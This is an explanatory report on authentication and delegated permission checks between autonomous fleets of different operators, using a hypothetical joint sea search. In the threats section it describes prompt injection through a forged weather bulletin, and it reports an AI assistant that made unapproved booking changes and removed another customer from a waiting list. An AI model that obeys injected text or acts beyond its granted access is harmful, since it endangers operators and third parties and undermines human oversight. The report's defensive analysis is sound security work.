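# Authentication and permission checks between autonomous fleets run by different organisations

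## What fleets run by different organisations must check about each other

Authentication and permission checks between autonomous fleets let machines that belong to different organisations establish who is making a request and whether to carry it out. In this field, an agent is a software system, or a vehicle controlled by one, that chooses and takes actions with little human direction. An operator is the organisation that runs a fleet of agents and answers for it, and a multi-operator fleet is made up of agents from two or more operators that work on a common task. Engineers have decades of experience with identity checks for people, and for programs inside one organisation. The methods for agents that deal with other organisations are newer, and most of the writing on them concerns company software. Little of it covers fleets that several states run together, so conclusions about those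 fleets rest mostly on inference.

### A joint search at sea

In a hypothetical search for a missing ship, State A sends uncrewed boats, State B sends coastguard drones, and contractor C runs planning software for State A. B has agreed to let A direct the drones within stated limits for this search, and A has delegated that task to C. In the afternoon, C's software sends one of B's drones a request to move to a new area and share its imagery until 18:00.

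Before the drone changes course, its software has to settle five questions:

1. Who is asking?
2. On whose authority?
3. Is this act within that authority?
4. Does the authority still hold?
5. What record will remain?

The request comes from a program that belongs to C. The program acts for State A, its principal, meaning the person or body on whose authority an agent acts. A's own power over the drone comes from its agreement with B. Such a series of grants is called a delegation chain, and several formats exist for recording one so that a machine can check it. The limits of the permission (which acts, on what, where, how much and until when) are its scope. Moving the drone and sharing its imagery are separate acts, and permission for one does not imply permission for the other.

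Authority can also end early. A may have ended C's contract at noon, or B may have closed the new area to make room for a helicopter, and a drone out of radio contact would not know about either change. The record matters because, if the drone hits that helicopter, investigators in both states will ask who sent it there, and A, B and C may each have reason to give a different account.

The American standards institute NIST has put much the same questions to industry. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an organisation should identify an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. Their proposed project covers only agents inside an enterprise. This first effort leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and C's planner may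 be such an agent to B's drone.

For vehicles, these checks also affect physical safety. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards, uses delivery drones as one example and treats authorisation as part of the safety case. The permission must define a safe operating envelope in machine-readable form, and a human operator must decide on high-consequence actions outside it. The envelope for B's drone might include a minimum battery reserve and a maximum altitude, regardless of the planner's instructions.

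### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

The technical answers rest on a few tools from cryptography. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same request always gives the same hash, but changing 18:00 to 19:00 in the request gives a completely different one. Some messages must share a hash, because there are more possible messages than hashes, but finding two that do by trial would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which no computer can make. A hash can therefore identify a message, but not its sender, since anyone can compute it.

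To tie a message to a sender, the planner generates two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it; nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public key to the private one on today's computers. With the private key the planner computes a digital signature over the hash H of its message m:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

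The drone computes H(m) afresh from the message it received and runs the matching test:

Verify(public key, H(m), signature) → valid or invalid

A valid result means that the signer held the private key and that the message was not changed in transit. The signature does not hide the message, which requires encryption, or show that the message is recent. Someone who recorded the request could send it again the next day with its signature intact. To prevent this, the planner usually signs the time and a single-use number along with the request, or the drone sends a fresh random challenge and requires a signature over it.

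The drone still needs to know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a short document, signed by an issuer, that ties a name to a public key for a limited time. C might issue one for "planner 4 of contractor C, valid until midnight". To check it, the drone needs the issuer's public key, or a further certificate for that key, and so on back to a key that it accepts without further proof. That key is called the trust anchor, and operators have to load it beforehand. The organisations have to agree on which trust anchors B should load and who vouches for C, because mathematics cannot settle these questions.

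An access-control token is a small signed data record that lists what its holder may do, such as directing one particular drone inside a particular area until 18:00. Certificates and tokens are both credentials, meaning signed or secret data that a party shows to prove its identity or permission. With some tokens, anyone who holds one can use it. Others name a public key, and the holder must also sign with the matching private key, so a copied token is useless alone. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) requires this proof of holding the private key whenever an agent authenticates. It recommends certificates and similar credentials that last hours or days, and access tokens that last minutes to hours. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The draft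 lapsed in September 2026 and was never a standard.

Authentication means checking that a party is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation means deciding whether an authenticated party may do a particular thing. If C's planner, with a valid certificate and signature, asked the drone to photograph B's naval harbour, the drone would authenticate the planner but should not authorise the request. The drone should also refuse a thief who presents a genuine permission to direct it but cannot sign with the key named in that permission.

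*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, puts these checks in sequence. Each organisation has an issuer that signs its agents' certificates with a private key. The two organisations first exchange the matching public keys, and nothing else, so that each can verify the other's certificates. An agent making a request signs it and attaches its certificate. The receiving side verifies the signature, then checks that the certificate comes from the other organisation's issuer, that the issuer is vouching only for its own organisation, that the certificate has not expired, and that the receiver has not cut off the other organisation. Before its own agent answers, the receiver also checks that the agent is running the approved model, tools and prompt. It then applies a policy to decide whether to allow the act, and logs each act it allows.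 King and colleagues want refusals logged too, with the time, the agent, its principal, the delegation chain, the operation and the policy behind the decision.

The example policy in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* lets outside requests read records but never write them. That rule would be too coarse for the search, because a request to move a drone is closer to writing than to reading, and B would need limits by area and hour. The simulation in *ATI* also ran all eight organisations in one process, so it provides no evidence of how the checks would work between separate operators over a poor radio link.

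### Why one organisation's methods fall short

If B's own planner were directing B's drone, the drone could make most of its checks through a single service, called an identity provider, which issues identities to staff and programs and lets administrators attach permissions to them. A trust domain is the set of machines and accounts whose identities one operator issues and manages. South finds that OAuth 2.1, the usual framework for giving software limited access to a service, works well for agents inside one trust domain but has significant gaps once they leave it. Some identity systems give a program its credential only after inspecting the machine it runs on, and these systems do not extend naturally to organisations that can neither see nor control each other's machines.

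A, B and C have no common identity provider, and neither state has much reason to let the other run one. The drone therefore faces the problems that *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes for services that receive a foreign agent. It has no prior basis for trusting the issuer of the planner's credential, no shared scheme for interpreting the permissions in it, and no way to verify that the delegation chain was created legitimately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can also mean different things on the two sides. For example, "until 18:00" could be local time or universal time, and it could refer to when the drone takes a picture or to when A receives it.

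The legal duties differ too. B is responsible under its own law for where its drone flies and whom it films, even when it is following A's instructions. Within a company, management can decide who was at fault and order any department to hand over its logs. Between organisations, each side's logs and identity systems stay within that organisation and are not compatible by default, as Reid and colleagues describe. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Once the drone has sent its imagery, B can only ask for it back or take legal action, and both happen at human speed.

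Secrecy limits what each side can inspect. Seeing the planner's software and C's contract might reassure B, and A might want to know where B's other aircraft are, but neither state is likely to show the other everything. How much of a delegation chain a party must reveal to obtain a decision is an open research problem, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). One candidate solution is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a party prove a statement without disclosing the data behind it, but nobody has established that it can reduce disclosure here while keeping the permission enforceable.

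Subcontracting lengthens the chain. C may hire another firm to model how wreckage drifts, and that firm may rent its computers from yet another. B may have signed an agreement with A without ever having heard of the firm whose calculation led its drone to move. *Authorization Architectures* describes agent actions whose chains span four or five trust boundaries, and concludes that no single organisation can assemble or verify such a chain.

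Software agents can be short-lived. C's planner might start a helper to work out one drone's route and end it four minutes later. A clerk at B's coastguard could not register the helper in that time, so the drone has to judge an agent that nobody at B has seen. Older arrangements for accepting another organisation's logins assume a lasting human identity and a single moment of login, and such agents have neither. They are also easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that someone can replicate a software image or a key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. A drone lasts for years and is harder to copy, because a chip inside it can hold a key that is hard to extract, but someone can pick the drone up and carry it away.

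### Five threats

An outsider with a radio but no valid credential can listen to messages, invent them, alter genuine ones or replay old ones. Encryption, signatures and fresh challenges protect against most of these attacks, provided that both parties authenticate. If only the planner did so, an outsider could pose as B's drone and send pictures of empty sea to A. An outsider can still jam the radio link, because authentication does not stop interference.

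An attacker with a stolen credential can send messages that pass every signature check. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, warns that credentials can be stolen when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them poorly. It recommends a separate cryptographic identity for every agent. Short credential lifetimes limit the loss. A thief who takes the planner's key-bound token and its key at 17:40 can use that token for only twenty minutes, until it expires.

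Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, can shorten this further, but only if the relying party, which receives the credential and decides whether to act on it, learns of the withdrawal. King and colleagues let relying parties use a stored list of revocations, refreshed every few minutes in sensitive settings and hourly in others. If the list is unavailable, King and colleagues suggest refusing the credential when the stakes are high, or accepting it and checking later when they are low. This rule works badly for a rescue, where the stakes are high but refusing the credential may leave someone in the water.

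An attacker who captures a machine gets more than a key. Suppose a fishing crew hauls one of A's boats aboard and sells it. The buyer has genuine hardware, its stored messages and perhaps a live connection to the fleet. Even if he cannot extract the private key from the boat's chip, he may be able to change the software around the chip and make it sign whatever he likes. One countermeasure is attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence of which software a machine is running. Company servers are kept in locked rooms and seldom face this threat, so advice written for them needs additions before it fits boats and drones.

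Credentials help least against the two remaining threats, an authenticated agent that misbehaves and a dishonest operator. In the first case, C's planner has its own key and a valid certificate, but its request is still wrong. The cause may be an error or prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a forged weather bulletin could contain a line telling planning software to clear all aircraft from the northern area, and the planner would then sign the order with its genuine key. Otsuka and colleagues observe that present methods authenticate an agent's certificate or token but not its model, its instructions or the intent behind its next act.

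The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker steers a trusted purchasing agent into changing contracts and approving payments. Because the agent acts under its own identity, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. This kind of failure can also happen without an attacker. In August 2026 the Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

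Tightly scoped permissions would help in such cases, since a booking system can block one customer's assistant from changing another customer's place. They help less when the harmful act is within the permission. C's planner is allowed to choose where in the search area the drone looks, so its permission also covers sending the drone to the wrong corner. The joint guidance advises organisations to use such AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the planner's job.

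When an operator is dishonest, the source of the credentials can't be trusted. A issues certificates to its own machines, so it can certify a spy boat as a rescue boat. B can sign last week's imagery as today's, and C can edit its logs before anyone asks for them. Every signature would verify, because a signature proves who made a statement, not whether it is true. Reid and colleagues, who study agents that cross organisational boundaries, expressly exclude failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, but two coastguards with a disputed sea border would have to consider them.

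## How delegated permission is expressed and checked

Before B's drone obeys the planner's signed request, it must link the signature to a permission that B gave State A, perhaps days earlier, and that then passed through C to the planner. Computer scientists worked out the logic for this in the 1980s and 1990s, for file servers and office networks, and current credential formats still follow it.

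### The "speaks for" relation

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, set out a theory of who stands behind a request and described a system built on it. They treat people, machines, organisations and cryptographic keys alike, as parties that make statements, and a request counts as a statement. X "speaks for" Y, written X ⇒ Y, when a listener may treat anything X says as if Y had said it:

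if X ⇒ Y and X says s, then Y says s

The relation is transitive, so if X ⇒ Y and Y ⇒ Z, then X ⇒ Z. A computer can observe only which channel a message came over, for instance which key signed it. Transitivity lets it trace the message from that key to the planner, then to C, and then to a name on B's list.

New links come from the handoff rule:

if Y says (X ⇒ Y), then X ⇒ Y

Each party can therefore appoint only its own spokesmen. C can make its planner speak for A only if C already speaks for A.

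In this full form, the relation gives a contractor too much authority. If the planner spoke for A without limit, its statement that A had accepted an invoice would count as A's own. Lampson and colleagues mention a qualified version, in which X speaks for Y only on certain matters, such as requests to read. The planner would then speak for A only on drone movements in the search area. The scope in a modern credential sets this kind of limit.

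The theory represents delegation as a compound party, "C for A". A first states that C may act for it, and C then accepts, because a request from "C for A" should have the backing of both. If B's list names "C for A", C cannot use that entry while it works for another client. Quoting A is not enough for C to qualify, since someone who quotes may be mistaken or lying. A's statement is valid for a short time, say 30 minutes, and C must ask A to renew it. Lampson and colleagues left open how to handle machines that lose contact, which happens routinely to drones at sea.

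None of these rules requires the parties to share an employer, provided that B already holds a key that it accepts as A's.

### Keys tied to acts

An ordinary certificate ties a key to a name, so the drone's software needs a second lookup from the name to the acts that B permits. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, pointed out that developers had to write this second lookup separately for every application, and that a mistake in it could be as dangerous as a wrong key. They proposed skipping the name, and their prototype, PolicyMaker, ties a key directly to a test on proposed actions. A company could accept purchase orders of up to $500 signed with one key, or up to $5,000 if they are countersigned with another authorised key, without recording who holds either key.

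PolicyMaker takes a list of keys, a description of the action they request, the credentials and the local policy. It looks for a chain of credentials from the policy to the requesting keys in which every test passes. The policy's owner can rely on other parties to issue credentials, and can limit what they may authorise and how many times they may pass that trust on. For example, B could let A's key authorise others for drone movements, but only one step deep, so that A could authorise C but C could not authorise its subcontractors.

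Adding a credential never reduces what a requester may do, so a requester gains nothing by hiding one. This also means that B cannot close an area by issuing another credential. It has to put the closure into the policy that its own drones apply.

### The confused deputy

Checking each party's permissions separately can still allow an act that nobody authorised. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operating system let a compiler write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

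Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to write statistics under its own permission and debugging output under the user's, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two permissions, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

B could create the same problem. Suppose B runs a gateway program that can command all its drones, and C's planner asks the gateway to move drone 12, which is on border patrol. The gateway checks that the planner may use the gateway, and drone 12 checks that the gateway may command it. Both checks pass, so the drone leaves the border, although neither check covered whether the planner may move drone 12.

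Hardy's remedy was the capability, a credential that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The planner would have to give the gateway a token for the drone to be moved, and the gateway would use that token instead of its own general authority. Because the planner holds a token for drone 7 but not for drone 12, it could not get the gateway to move drone 12.

### Looking up permission or carrying it

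The main alternative is the access control list, on which the owner of a resource records who may do what. Its great advantage is that people can read it, so an officer at B's coastguard can open one list and see that C may move four drones. If the officer deletes C's entry, every machine that checks the list will refuse C from then on. Investigators can also use the names on the list to find out whom to call. With capabilities, B may not know how many copies exist or where they have gone.

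Capabilities suit agents that exist only briefly. When C's planner starts a helper that will run for four minutes, it can give the helper a token for one drone and one task, and nobody at B has to register anything. The drone can check the token without consulting a central list. The helper also has no extra authority that it could misuse by mistake.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, compared the two mechanisms mathematically in a small programming language. Both stopped code from writing where it had no permission to. Access control was strictly more permissive, because it let code hold a reference it could not use, while their version of capabilities stopped the code from obtaining the reference. The researchers also proved that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. Capabilities work when the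 attacker names the target, as the Tymshare user did, but can fail when the attacker influences which of its own permissions the deputy uses. The conditions under which capabilities would suffice made the language useless for almost all practical purposes, so they turned to tracking where each piece of data came from.

That result applies to prompt injection. A forged weather bulletin can cause C's planner to use a token it already properly holds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted text causes an agent to act with the user's authority. It recommends checking both the delegation chain and the origin of the text that prompted an action.

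The sensible arrangement for B's drone uses both mechanisms, so the request carries a narrow credential and the drone also applies B's own list or policy.

### OAuth token exchange

Token exchange is an extension of OAuth that lets a program trade one token for another. It can record that one party acts for another. In the search it could work as follows:

1. A's authorisation server issues a token to A's search coordinator.
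2. C's mission office sends this token to the server together with a token that identifies the office. It names B's drone gateway as the intended recipient and lists the scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies its rules and issues a new token, in which the coordinator is the subject and the mission office is the actor.
4. C's planner repeats the exchange, with the new token and its own.

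In simplified form, the planner's token then reads:

```
issuer:    A's authorisation server
subject:   A's search coordinator
actor:     planner 4 of C
             actor before it: C's mission office
audience:  B's drone gateway
scope:     drone.move  imagery.send
expires:   18:00
```

The inner entry is the nested actor claim. Without any actor claim, the token would amount to impersonation, because B could not tell the planner from the coordinator.

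Under the standard, a relying party such as B bases its decision on the subject, the current actor and the other top-level fields. The nested entries for earlier actors are for information only. A's server signs the whole token, so B has only A's assertion that C's office took part, with no signature from C. Attenuation, the rule that each step may narrow a permission but never widen it, also depends on how A has set up its server, because the server's own rules determine whether the new scope is narrower than the old one.

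Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but does not support chains of several steps or delayed exchanges across organisations, and does not map its scopes to what an agent can do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if conditions change. Connectivity is also a problem for two states, because every exchange needs a connection to the server and C's helper on a boat may not have one.

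### Macaroons

Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a credential without contacting anyone. They rely on a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short tag from which nobody can recover the key.

Suppose B shares a secret key k with drone 7 and issues a macaroon with the identifier "search 31". B adds the restriction r₁, its limits for A. A adds r₂, its limits for C, and C adds r₃, its limits for the planner. Each tag serves as the key for the next:

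t₀ = HMAC(k, "search 31")

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, r₁)

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, r₂)

t₃ = HMAC(t₂, r₃)

HMAC is the usual keyed hash. The planner receives the identifier, the three restrictions and the last tag, t₃. When it sends these to the drone, the drone starts from k, recomputes the four tags, compares the last one with t₃, and checks that the request meets every restriction. To remove r₃, the planner would need t₂, which it never received and cannot derive from t₃. It can add a fourth restriction for a helper, because it can use t₃ as the key for the next tag. The way the tags are computed therefore lets a holder narrow the permission but not widen it (attenuation), without a server to enforce this.

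An investigator in State A cannot verify the macaroon without B's secret k, and anyone who has k can forge a macaroon with restrictions that A never wrote. The format therefore works well for B's own decision at the drone but is poor evidence in a later dispute between A and B. If B used one k for the whole fleet, someone who extracted it from a captured drone could command the rest, so each drone needs a separate key. Anyone who copies a plain macaroon can also use it, unless one of its restrictions requires a fresh signature from a named key.

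Newer designs replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that combines identity, narrowing permissions and a record of origin in a chain that holders can only add to. Other designs let a language model choose the scope that fits a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that cryptography stops later delegates in these systems from expanding the permission, but the first scope depends on the model's judgement. If the model grants access to the whole fleet when the task needs one drone, the later signatures won't correct the error.

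### Authenticated delegation for AI agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues, adapts these ideas to AI agents. It is separate from South's paper for the OpenID Foundation. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth. One token identifies the human user, a second identifies and describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and specifies what the agent may do. The service can then tell that it is dealing with an agent and which user the agent acts for. South and colleagues also propose translating a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that a person can inspect and a machine can enforce.

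This last part addresses a problem that older systems seldom had. Conventional programs take actions that their programmers foresaw, but an agent may take a step that nobody listed in its scope. Ibrahim and Li, who build on this work, find it more practical to limit the resources an agent may touch than to list every action. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. They say delegation tokens let companies reuse their existing identity systems, though an agent that hands work to a second agent still needs further nested tokens.

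The proposal starts from a human user with an account. In the search, A's coordinator would fill that role. B must still accept A's issuer and understand the terms A uses.

### The search in numbers

The agreement between the states gives distances from a corner of the search area. B's grant to A comes first, then A's grant to C, then C's grant to its planner. B's policy changed during the afternoon because a helicopter is working in the north.

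| | Acts | East (km) | North (km) | Altitude (m) | Drones | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's grant to A | move, send imagery, drop marker | 0–60 | 0–40 | 50–400 | 6 | 20:00 |
| A's grant to C | move, send imagery | 10–50 | 0–40 | 50–300 | 4 | 19:00 |
| C's grant to planner | move, send imagery | 20–60 | 0–30 | 100–350 | 2 | 18:00 |
| B's policy now | move, send imagery, return to base | 0–60 | 0–25 | 120–400 | 5 | 18:30 |
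| **In force** | move, send imagery | 20–50 | 0–25 | 120–300 | 2 | 18:00 |

The permission in force is the intersection of the four scopes, meaning the acts and places that all four allow, and it ends at the earliest of the four times:

S = S(B→A) ∩ S(A→C) ∩ S(C→planner) ∩ P(B)

end = min(20:00, 19:00, 18:00, 18:30) = 18:00

The planner can use an area of 30 by 25 kilometres, or 750 square kilometres, out of the 2,400 that B opened to A. At 17:50 it may send a drone to a point 30 kilometres east and 20 north at 200 metres. It may not send one 55 kilometres east because A's grant stops at 50, although both B and C allow it. A point 28 kilometres north is also off limits because of the helicopter, which the planner may have no information about. If B reopens the north at 17:15, the northern limit returns to 30 kilometres, where C's grant ends.

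C's grant mistakenly extends ten kilometres further east and fifty metres higher than A's. A strict server would refuse to issue such a credential, and C would learn of the error at once. With macaroons, the excess has no effect because every restriction has to hold. Both results are safe for B, but the refusal reveals the mistake before anyone plans a flight that relies on it.

Ibrahim and Li apply the same principle in software. Their delegation rules operate together with a domain's existing policy, and an agent may act only if both allow it. They support this with formal proofs and speed measurements on large synthetic policies. The proofs cover the case where one engine evaluates all the rules, but A and B would each run their own engine.

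### When the two sides use different words

Distances and times are easy to compare once the two sides agree on a map and a time zone, but permitted actions are harder. Suppose A's credential permits "surface observation", which A's handbook defines as visible-light and infrared pictures. B's policy permits "visual imagery" and forbids "thermal imagery" near its harbours. A program that compares these strings finds no match, and a language model's comparison would only be a guess.

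PolicyMaker passed descriptions of actions through without interpreting them, and left each application to supply their meaning. This worked as long as one organisation wrote both the policy and the request.

A cautious translator would interpret permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. If B is unsure whether "surface observation" includes infrared, it should translate the permission as visible light only. If A forbids "close approach" and B does not know the distance, B should forbid anything within the largest distance A might plausibly mean. Such a translation never exceeds what the grantor intended, but each organisation in the chain may remove some legitimate authority, so a lawful request may fail after several translations.

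A restriction can be translated correctly and still be lost at the next interface. Zhou and Zhang argue that a restriction has to keep its meaning across every system the work passes through. For example, a policy that limits disclosure to an approved recipient must continue to bind later agents and their tools. If B's drone has an "upload" command with no field for the recipient, the command cannot carry A's restriction on who may see the pictures.

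Limiting resources, as Ibrahim and Li suggest, avoids part of the difficulty, because a drone's serial number means the same thing in both states. It does not define what "share" permits the recipient to do with a picture. People from A and B have to agree on such terms beforehand, with test cases, and their machines should refuse terms the agreement does not cover.

### When parallel agents overspend a limit

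The planner is allowed to use two drones at once. A credential can state that limit but can't track how many drones are flying, so drone 7 cannot use its own credential to check whether two others are already in the air. If the planner copies its token to three helpers and each helper directs two drones, all six drones receive a valid token and fly.

Limits on total time or money fail in the same way. Say B has allowed A ten hours of drone flight, of which 60 minutes remain. Two helpers ask for 45 minutes each at the same moment. Each request is checked against the same 60-minute balance, so both pass. The drones fly for 90 minutes, 30 more than B allowed, although neither helper broke a rule it could see.

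*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) identifies this fault in payment systems, where two simultaneous requests can together exceed a limit because both read the same balance. It proposes an atomic reservation, which checks the balance and subtracts the amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. The first helper would reserve 45 minutes, leaving 15, and the second would have to ask for less or wait. The system then issues a single-use, short-lived credential containing a hash of the exact transaction, so any material change voids the approval.

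Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells the system, and they present it as a design for payments. A bank can refuse to move money until it has checked the central record of the balance. B's drones may be unable to reach such a record, and the two states would have to decide who keeps it. B is the natural choice for its own drones, but A may want its own count of the hours it will pay for.

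B could instead divide the remaining time beforehand and give each helper 30 minutes. This works without a connection and never exceeds 60 minutes, but it can leave time unused. If one helper needs only 10 minutes and the other needs 45, the second search stops 15 minutes short while 20 of the first helper's minutes go unused.

Zhou and Zhang describe a single-session system that tracks budgets as well as scope and past actions. Its guarantee depends on the system admitting requests one at a time, which is hard to ensure with several fleets in different places.

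### When results are combined

Permission to see two things separately does not always include permission to see them together. Tallam describes an agent that reads one dataset, a second agent that reads another, and a third that combines their results for a user. Even if each agent reads its data lawfully, someone has to decide whether the third agent and the user may see the combination.

In the search, B lets A and C use the drone pictures, and A lets C see the positions of its boats. C combines the two on a map to show which water is still unsearched. The map may also reveal when B's aircraft leave the border unwatched, which neither source showed alone. If C's software gives the map the looser of the two sources' labels, or no label, some restrictions on the source data are lost, which in effect widens the permission.

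The strict alternative is to show the result only to those who may see every source. Suppose A, B and C may see the pictures, A and C may see the boats' positions, and only A may see medical notes on the missing crew. Only A may then open a map that combines all three. B's coastguard cannot open a map made partly from its own pictures, and C cannot open the map that its own planner drew. To share the map more widely, someone has to authorise a release or prepare a version without the medical notes.

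Intersection also fails to account for what can be inferred from combined data. A and C are each allowed to see both the pictures and the boats, so the rule lets them see the overlay, even though they can learn about B's patrols from it. Lampson and colleagues expressly left information flow control out of their theory, so "speaks for" cannot solve this problem. *Authorization Architectures* names limits on aggregation as one of two main gaps in existing mechanisms. Tallam adds that such failures can happen without an attacker, and cites preliminary evidence from a production enterprise system.

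Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain after the right to see its source has ended. If B withdraws its pictures at 17:00, the map that C made at 16:50 still contains them.

### Strictest-member limits in a coalition

States that fight or patrol together already combine permissions by intersection. Each state restricts how its forces may be used, through what are known as national caveats, and a joint operation stays within what all the participants accept. People have traditionally agreed these limits before deployment and supervised them afterwards. Machines now apply some of these rules themselves, and Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* warns that one formation may contain some systems that would fire on a contact under one state's rules and others that would hold fire under another's. Air University's research agenda, *Autonomous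 Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, still lists coordinating such rules as work to be done.

Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* proposed in 2026 that software compute the joint limit on autonomy. Each state would publish a machine-readable profile listing the levels of autonomy it permits, such as defensive interception only, engagement under human supervision, or engagement the system starts itself. The software would map the states' levels onto one another and take the strictest as the limit for all. It would recompute the limit whenever a member joined or left, a state amended its profile, or the mission changed.

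On a scale of 1 to 3, four member states at levels 3, 2, 2 and 1 have a limit of min(3, 2, 2, 1) = 1. If the strictest member leaves, the limit rises to 2. The remaining states still follow their own rules, but the departing state's pictures and target data may stay in the joint system, and it may have supplied them on the understanding that level 1 applied. Geopolitical Monitor handles the related case of jointly built systems by giving them a permanent profile with the strictest rules of the states that built them. It also lets reductions take effect at once but requires fresh authorisation for increases, so a state's departure would not automatically loosen the rules.

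Members can also use the formula as a veto. A state that lowers its own level from 2 to 1 in mid-operation lowers the limit for everyone. Geopolitical Monitor is right that no member is bound by another's more permissive ceiling, but every member is bound by the strictest one. This undercuts the proposal's rule that an agreed number of states must sign each order to strike. In its example of a patrol by the United States, Japan, India and Australia, two of the four signatures are enough for targets that the states have vetted beforehand. An order would be valid without the other two signatures, but either of the states that declined to sign could stop it by amending its profile. The others could respond by dropping that state from the roster and acting without it, so its veto covers only joint action. To keep members from overriding the signature rule in this way, a coalition would have to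 agree when a member may change its profile, and with how much notice.

The same two-of-four rule can allow contradictory orders if jamming splits the members into two pairs, because each pair can produce two valid signatures. Two separate groups cannot both reach a threshold of k signatures among n members if 2k is greater than n, so four members need three signatures to prevent this. Geopolitical Monitor addresses the danger of a split by reducing the coalition's authority whenever a member is out of reach. That prevents contradictory strikes, but it also lets an enemy reduce that authority by jamming one ship.

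Choosing the "strictest" level also works only if the levels can be ranked. One state may allow its machines to intercept missiles and track people, while another may allow them to intercept missiles and jam radios. Neither state is stricter overall, but their permissions still overlap because both allow interception. Duties are harder to combine because the machines must meet both states' duties, whereas permissions are narrowed to those both states grant. If B requires live video of every act by a machine under its authority and A forbids sending live video abroad, the two states can permit exactly the same acts and still leave their machines no lawful way to perform them together.

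## How one organisation comes to accept another's credentials

B's drone can check the planner's credentials only if they lead back to a public key that the drone already trusts. Each operator normally has a root, the key at the top of its own chain of certificates, and B has no automatic reason to accept C's root. There are five main ways to get one operator's machines to trust another operator's root. With two states and a contractor, almost any of them would work. A regional patrol of six states, each with one contractor, has twelve operators, and the choice of method then affects how much work they face and how much damage one of them can do to the rest.

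### Five routes to a trusted key

Under a common root, all twelve operators load the same trust anchor. The holder of the root certifies one issuer for each operator, and each issuer certifies its operator's agents. When C's planner contacts drone 7, the drone verifies that C's issuer signed the planner's certificate and that the common root signed the issuer's. It checks no further because B loaded that root before launch.

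With pairwise cross-certification, every operator keeps its own root. B examines how C issues certificates and then signs a certificate for C's root, known as a cross-certificate. To authenticate C's planner, B's drone follows a path from the planner's certificate through C's root and the cross-certificate to B's root, which is the drone's trust anchor. For the planner to authenticate the drone, C must also certify B's root. If B certifies A's root and A certifies C's, the drone can build a path from B through A to C, even if B has never examined C. B can prevent this in X.509, the usual certificate format, by limiting how many issuers may follow A.

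A bridge authority is an issuer that exists to connect other issuers. Each operator and the bridge certify each other's roots. The drone follows the chain from the planner's certificate to C's root, then to the bridge's certificate for C's root, then to B's certificate for the bridge, and again ends at B's root. The bridge is not a trust anchor, so B can withdraw its certificate for the bridge without stopping its own drones from recognising one another. The US government runs such a bridge for its agencies and their partners.

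The operators could also use a shared list of accepted roots. A list keeper checks each applicant, adds its root and signs the list. The drone verifies the planner's certificate with C's root, finds that root on the list, and verifies the list with the keeper's public key. Web browsers use lists of roots too, and states share such lists to verify passports.

The fifth arrangement uses decentralised identifiers, or DIDs. A DID is a name that can be used to look up a document containing its owner's public keys, and the owner can create one without applying to a central issuer. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of an identifier, for example that it is a planner working for C. The planner sends this credential to the drone and signs a fresh challenge with its own key. The drone uses C's identifier to look up C's public key and verifies the credential with it. B must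 also decide whether to accept C as an issuer, because anyone can create an identifier and call it C. B can list C's identifier as an accepted issuer, or it can accept a second credential in which A names C as its contractor.

Some decentralised identifiers (DIDs) lead to a page on the owner's website, so they depend on domain names and web certificates, just as the website does. Others encode a public key directly, so they need no lookup, but the owner cannot replace a stolen key without changing the DID.

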